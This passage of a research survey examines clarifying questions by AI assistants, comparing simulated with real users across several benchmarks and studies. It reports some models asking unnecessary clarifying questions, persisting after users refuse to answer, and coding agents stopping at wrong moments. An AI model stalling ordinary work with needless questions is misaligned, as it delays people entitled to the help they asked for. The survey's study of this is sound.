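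No controlled experiment appears to have measured whether having a person approve a draft specification makes the finished program more correct. Agarwal and colleagues propose one that would come close. Developers would do the same tasks in three ways: with no specification, with one they write and give to the agent, and with one they write but withhold from it. If the withheld specification helped as much as the shared one, the benefit would come from developers thinking the task through before prompting the agent.

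## Do results from simulated users hold for people?

The experiment that Agarwal and colleagues propose would need real developers. Most experiments on recovering missing information have instead used a simulated user, which usually knows the full task, answers exactly, stays consistent and never tires. People often differ in all of these ways, and each difference probably biases the results.

| Simulated user | What a person may do | Probable effect on the results |
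|---|---|---|
| Knows the full task | Has never measured or decided the missing fact | Recovery looks too easy |
| Answers exactly | Gives a rough figure, or answers a different question | Recovery looks too easy, as with the exact replies in the SAILOR tests |
| Stays consistent | Changes the goal halfway through | Early answers look more dependable than they are |
| Never tires | Skims the questions or leaves | Methods that ask many questions look better than they are |

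Simulated users can also make clarification look less effective than it would be with people. A simulated user given only the original text can't provide any other information, and it usually waits for a question. A person might volunteer a missing fact or interrupt when the work goes wrong.

### Difficult simulated users

One response is to make the simulated user less helpful. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,020 unclear requests, such as "Tell me how to reach London", each paired with a clarifying question. It then adds a reply from each of six types of simulated user, which gives 6,120 short dialogues. One type answers precisely. The others answer vaguely, go off topic, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to answer.

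The tested model reads the dialogue so far and decides whether to ask or answer. It should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four types of reply. The table shows how often five of the ten models chose correctly.

| Model | Precise | Refuses | Vague | Contradictory | Off topic | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
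| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 94.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 60.3% | 38.8% |

Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to answer too early holds for Qwen2.5 7B, but Claude and Gemini more often asked unnecessary questions. The ten models answered about 23% of the opening requests without asking a question, although every request needed one. But after a precise reply, Claude and Gemini asked another question more than half the time, and Gemini nearly always kept asking a user who had refused.

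Reported accuracy also drops as the dialogue continues, from an average of 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second and 49% at the third. These figures seem to count a dialogue as correct only if the model has made no mistake up to that point. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose correctly in 53.4% of first turns and 71.2% of second turns. The product of these rates is 38.0%, which is its reported score for the second turn. The same calculation matches the scores of the other nine models to within a percentage point. Much of the drop therefore comes from having more chances to make a mistake.

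The team also built ClarifyAgent, which tracks missing and conflicting facts and predicts the user's type. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4%. However, it chooses from the same six types the benchmark uses, and real people may not fit any of them. The benchmark's replies are also fixed in advance, so asking a better question doesn't improve the answer.

### The same tasks with people and simulated users

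*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the user, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

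The simulated users made the agent's work easier by giving details early and cooperating when it made mistakes. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Telling GPT-5 mini how people behave did not fix this, and in a small test its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

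Simulated users can make agents look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shopping tasks with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of runs with a simulated user, it succeeded with 39.0% of the Americans. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. Part of the second difference is probably chance, because the team picked those tasks after only five failed runs, and a sixth might have succeeded.

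The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people: it was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the simulated user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of a few points between two clarification methods could therefore depend on which model plays the user.

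Simulated users may be more useful for ranking assistants than for predicting how often they succeed. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on mathematics problems or documents, and compared people's ratings of the assistants with ratings from simulated conversations. Agreement was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated user was given a real participant's profile.

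In the mathematics task, simulated students averaged about 90 words per message without profiles and 24 with them, compared with 16 for people. Each profile came from that participant's own conversation, so a developer without such conversations may not get the same improvement.

### People who have the facts and leave them out

The people in the τ-bench studies could see the whole task, and so could those in Chang, Anderson and Hofman's *ChatBench* (2025), which Laban and Hayashi cite for their figure of 34%. *ChatBench* participants had to answer multiple-choice questions from a standard test by chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The 34% is a narrower measure than Laban and Hayashi describe. It counts only conversations in which the person's first real message closely matched the question, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. The share of people who gave the full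 question at the start must therefore be at least 34%.

Omissions still hurt accuracy when the users were real people. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations where the person got the answer wrong even though GPT-4o always answered the same question correctly on its own. In 69% of them, the person's first message did not closely match the question, often because they had asked something related but less complete. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Results from a simulated user greatly overestimated how well people would do until the researchers trained the simulator on real conversations.

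With medical advice, there is a further loss after the model responds. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home.

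Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When people described the situation, the models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The control group did better than the people who used a model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages lacked necessary information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later.

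More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, partly because it had also suggested wrong ones and people couldn't tell which to believe. When simulated patients replaced the participants, the scores were higher and only weakly related to the human results. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a person still has to recognise and use the right answer.

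### Clarifying questions can make people check less

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions in a controlled experiment with 180 people. Each person made three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The assistant's responses came from paragraphs prepared in advance, and two of every three broke one of the stated requirements.

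For example, the lock had to be working within a week, but nobody had said who should install it. The assistant might ask who will install it and then recommend a lock that the user can install themselves but that takes two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
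| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the person named the error | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The others suggest that questions made people happier with the assistant but less careful. People were less careful about the topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of the faulty responses when the error concerned one of those topics and 43% when it concerned something else. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the matter, or liked seeing their own preference in the text.

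The experiment can't show whether questions make responses more accurate, because both groups received the same number of faulty responses. In practice, a good question could prevent more errors than it causes people to overlook. The reading time also excludes the time people spent answering questions. The researchers paid participants to finish, so the results are weak evidence of how many people would give up when an assistant keeps asking questions.

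### Questions in everyday use

Records of ordinary conversations avoid the artificial setting, but nobody knows for certain what the user wanted. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used GPT-4o mini to label messages in two collections of real chats, WildChat and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. That looks low compared with the 24% of requests that lacked an important fact in Herlihy and colleagues' sample, although the two studies used different conversations.

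The claim that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify things compares assistants with the people using them, who did so in 6% of their turns. In MultiWOZ, a dataset where a person plays the assistant, the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns.

The bigger difference was that the models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 23% of their turns with a model and 7% with a person. Some of this may be because the MultiWOZ tasks differ from ordinary chats. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. These people had abandoned one conversation and continued the task in another, which simulated users rarely do.

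Coding agents stop for many reasons besides missing information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice of approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

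People also supplied facts without being asked. Experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns and new users in 5%, and about a third of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrected the agent. A simulated user that only answers questions leaves out this way of recovering missing information. Claude itself classified these sessions, and Anthropic notes that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. The data also can't show how often the agent should have asked a question but assumed something without saying so.

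### When the user does not know the answer

Clarification is hardest when the user can't answer the question. Suppose the shop owner's courier service needs a penalty for late deliveries, but the owner has never put a price on lateness. Asking again won't help, but the model has at least four other options.

| Option | What the owner has to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice of values | Which value sounds right | A guess may end up recorded as a fact |
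| Show the consequences of each choice | Which plan is better | The model has to work out each plan correctly |
| State a default and continue | Whether the assumption is acceptable | The owner may not read it |
| Return results for several values | Which range applies | The number of results grows quickly |

Offering choices makes a question easier to answer, but not necessarily correctly. OR-Clarify's simulated user knew the right answer, but an owner who doesn't know it might just pick the middle option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people answering difficult questions about films were less willing to admit ignorance when they could consult a chatbot, even if its advice was wrong. Answering a chatbot's question is a different situation, but the finding is a reason to include "I don't know" among the options and to leave the point open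 if the owner picks it.

Showing people the consequences of each option lets them choose between plans instead of answering a question about an abstract number. Suppose that with one van, deliveries would be late by a total of 40 minutes a day, and a second van would prevent this for $60. The owner may not know what a minute of lateness is worth, but may know immediately whether avoiding the delay is worth $60. The questions in *Is That Clear?* similarly gave a benefit and a downside for each option. Participants rated these questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% said the questions took extra effort.

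The model can also work out where the best plan changes. If the penalty is p dollars per minute, one van is cheaper when

40p < 60

or when p is below $1.50. If every plausible penalty is between 20 cents and $1, the owner doesn't need to choose a value because one van is always cheaper. This works well for one missing number. With five missing facts and three possible values for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so the model would have to show only those that change the plan.

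A stated default takes the least effort and suits a choice that is easy to reverse. The model might write, "I have assumed that lateness costs $1 a minute, so the plan uses one van." People who have just answered questions seem to read the response less carefully, so that line would be safer before the plan than at the end. No experiment appears to have compared these four options among people who really lacked the answer.

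These options help with preferences, because the owner is entitled to decide how much lateness matters, but they can't settle physical facts. A researcher who doesn't know a fluid's viscosity can look at simulations for several values, yet preferring one result is no evidence that its value is right. Until someone measures the viscosity or looks it up, the model can only report what would follow from each value.
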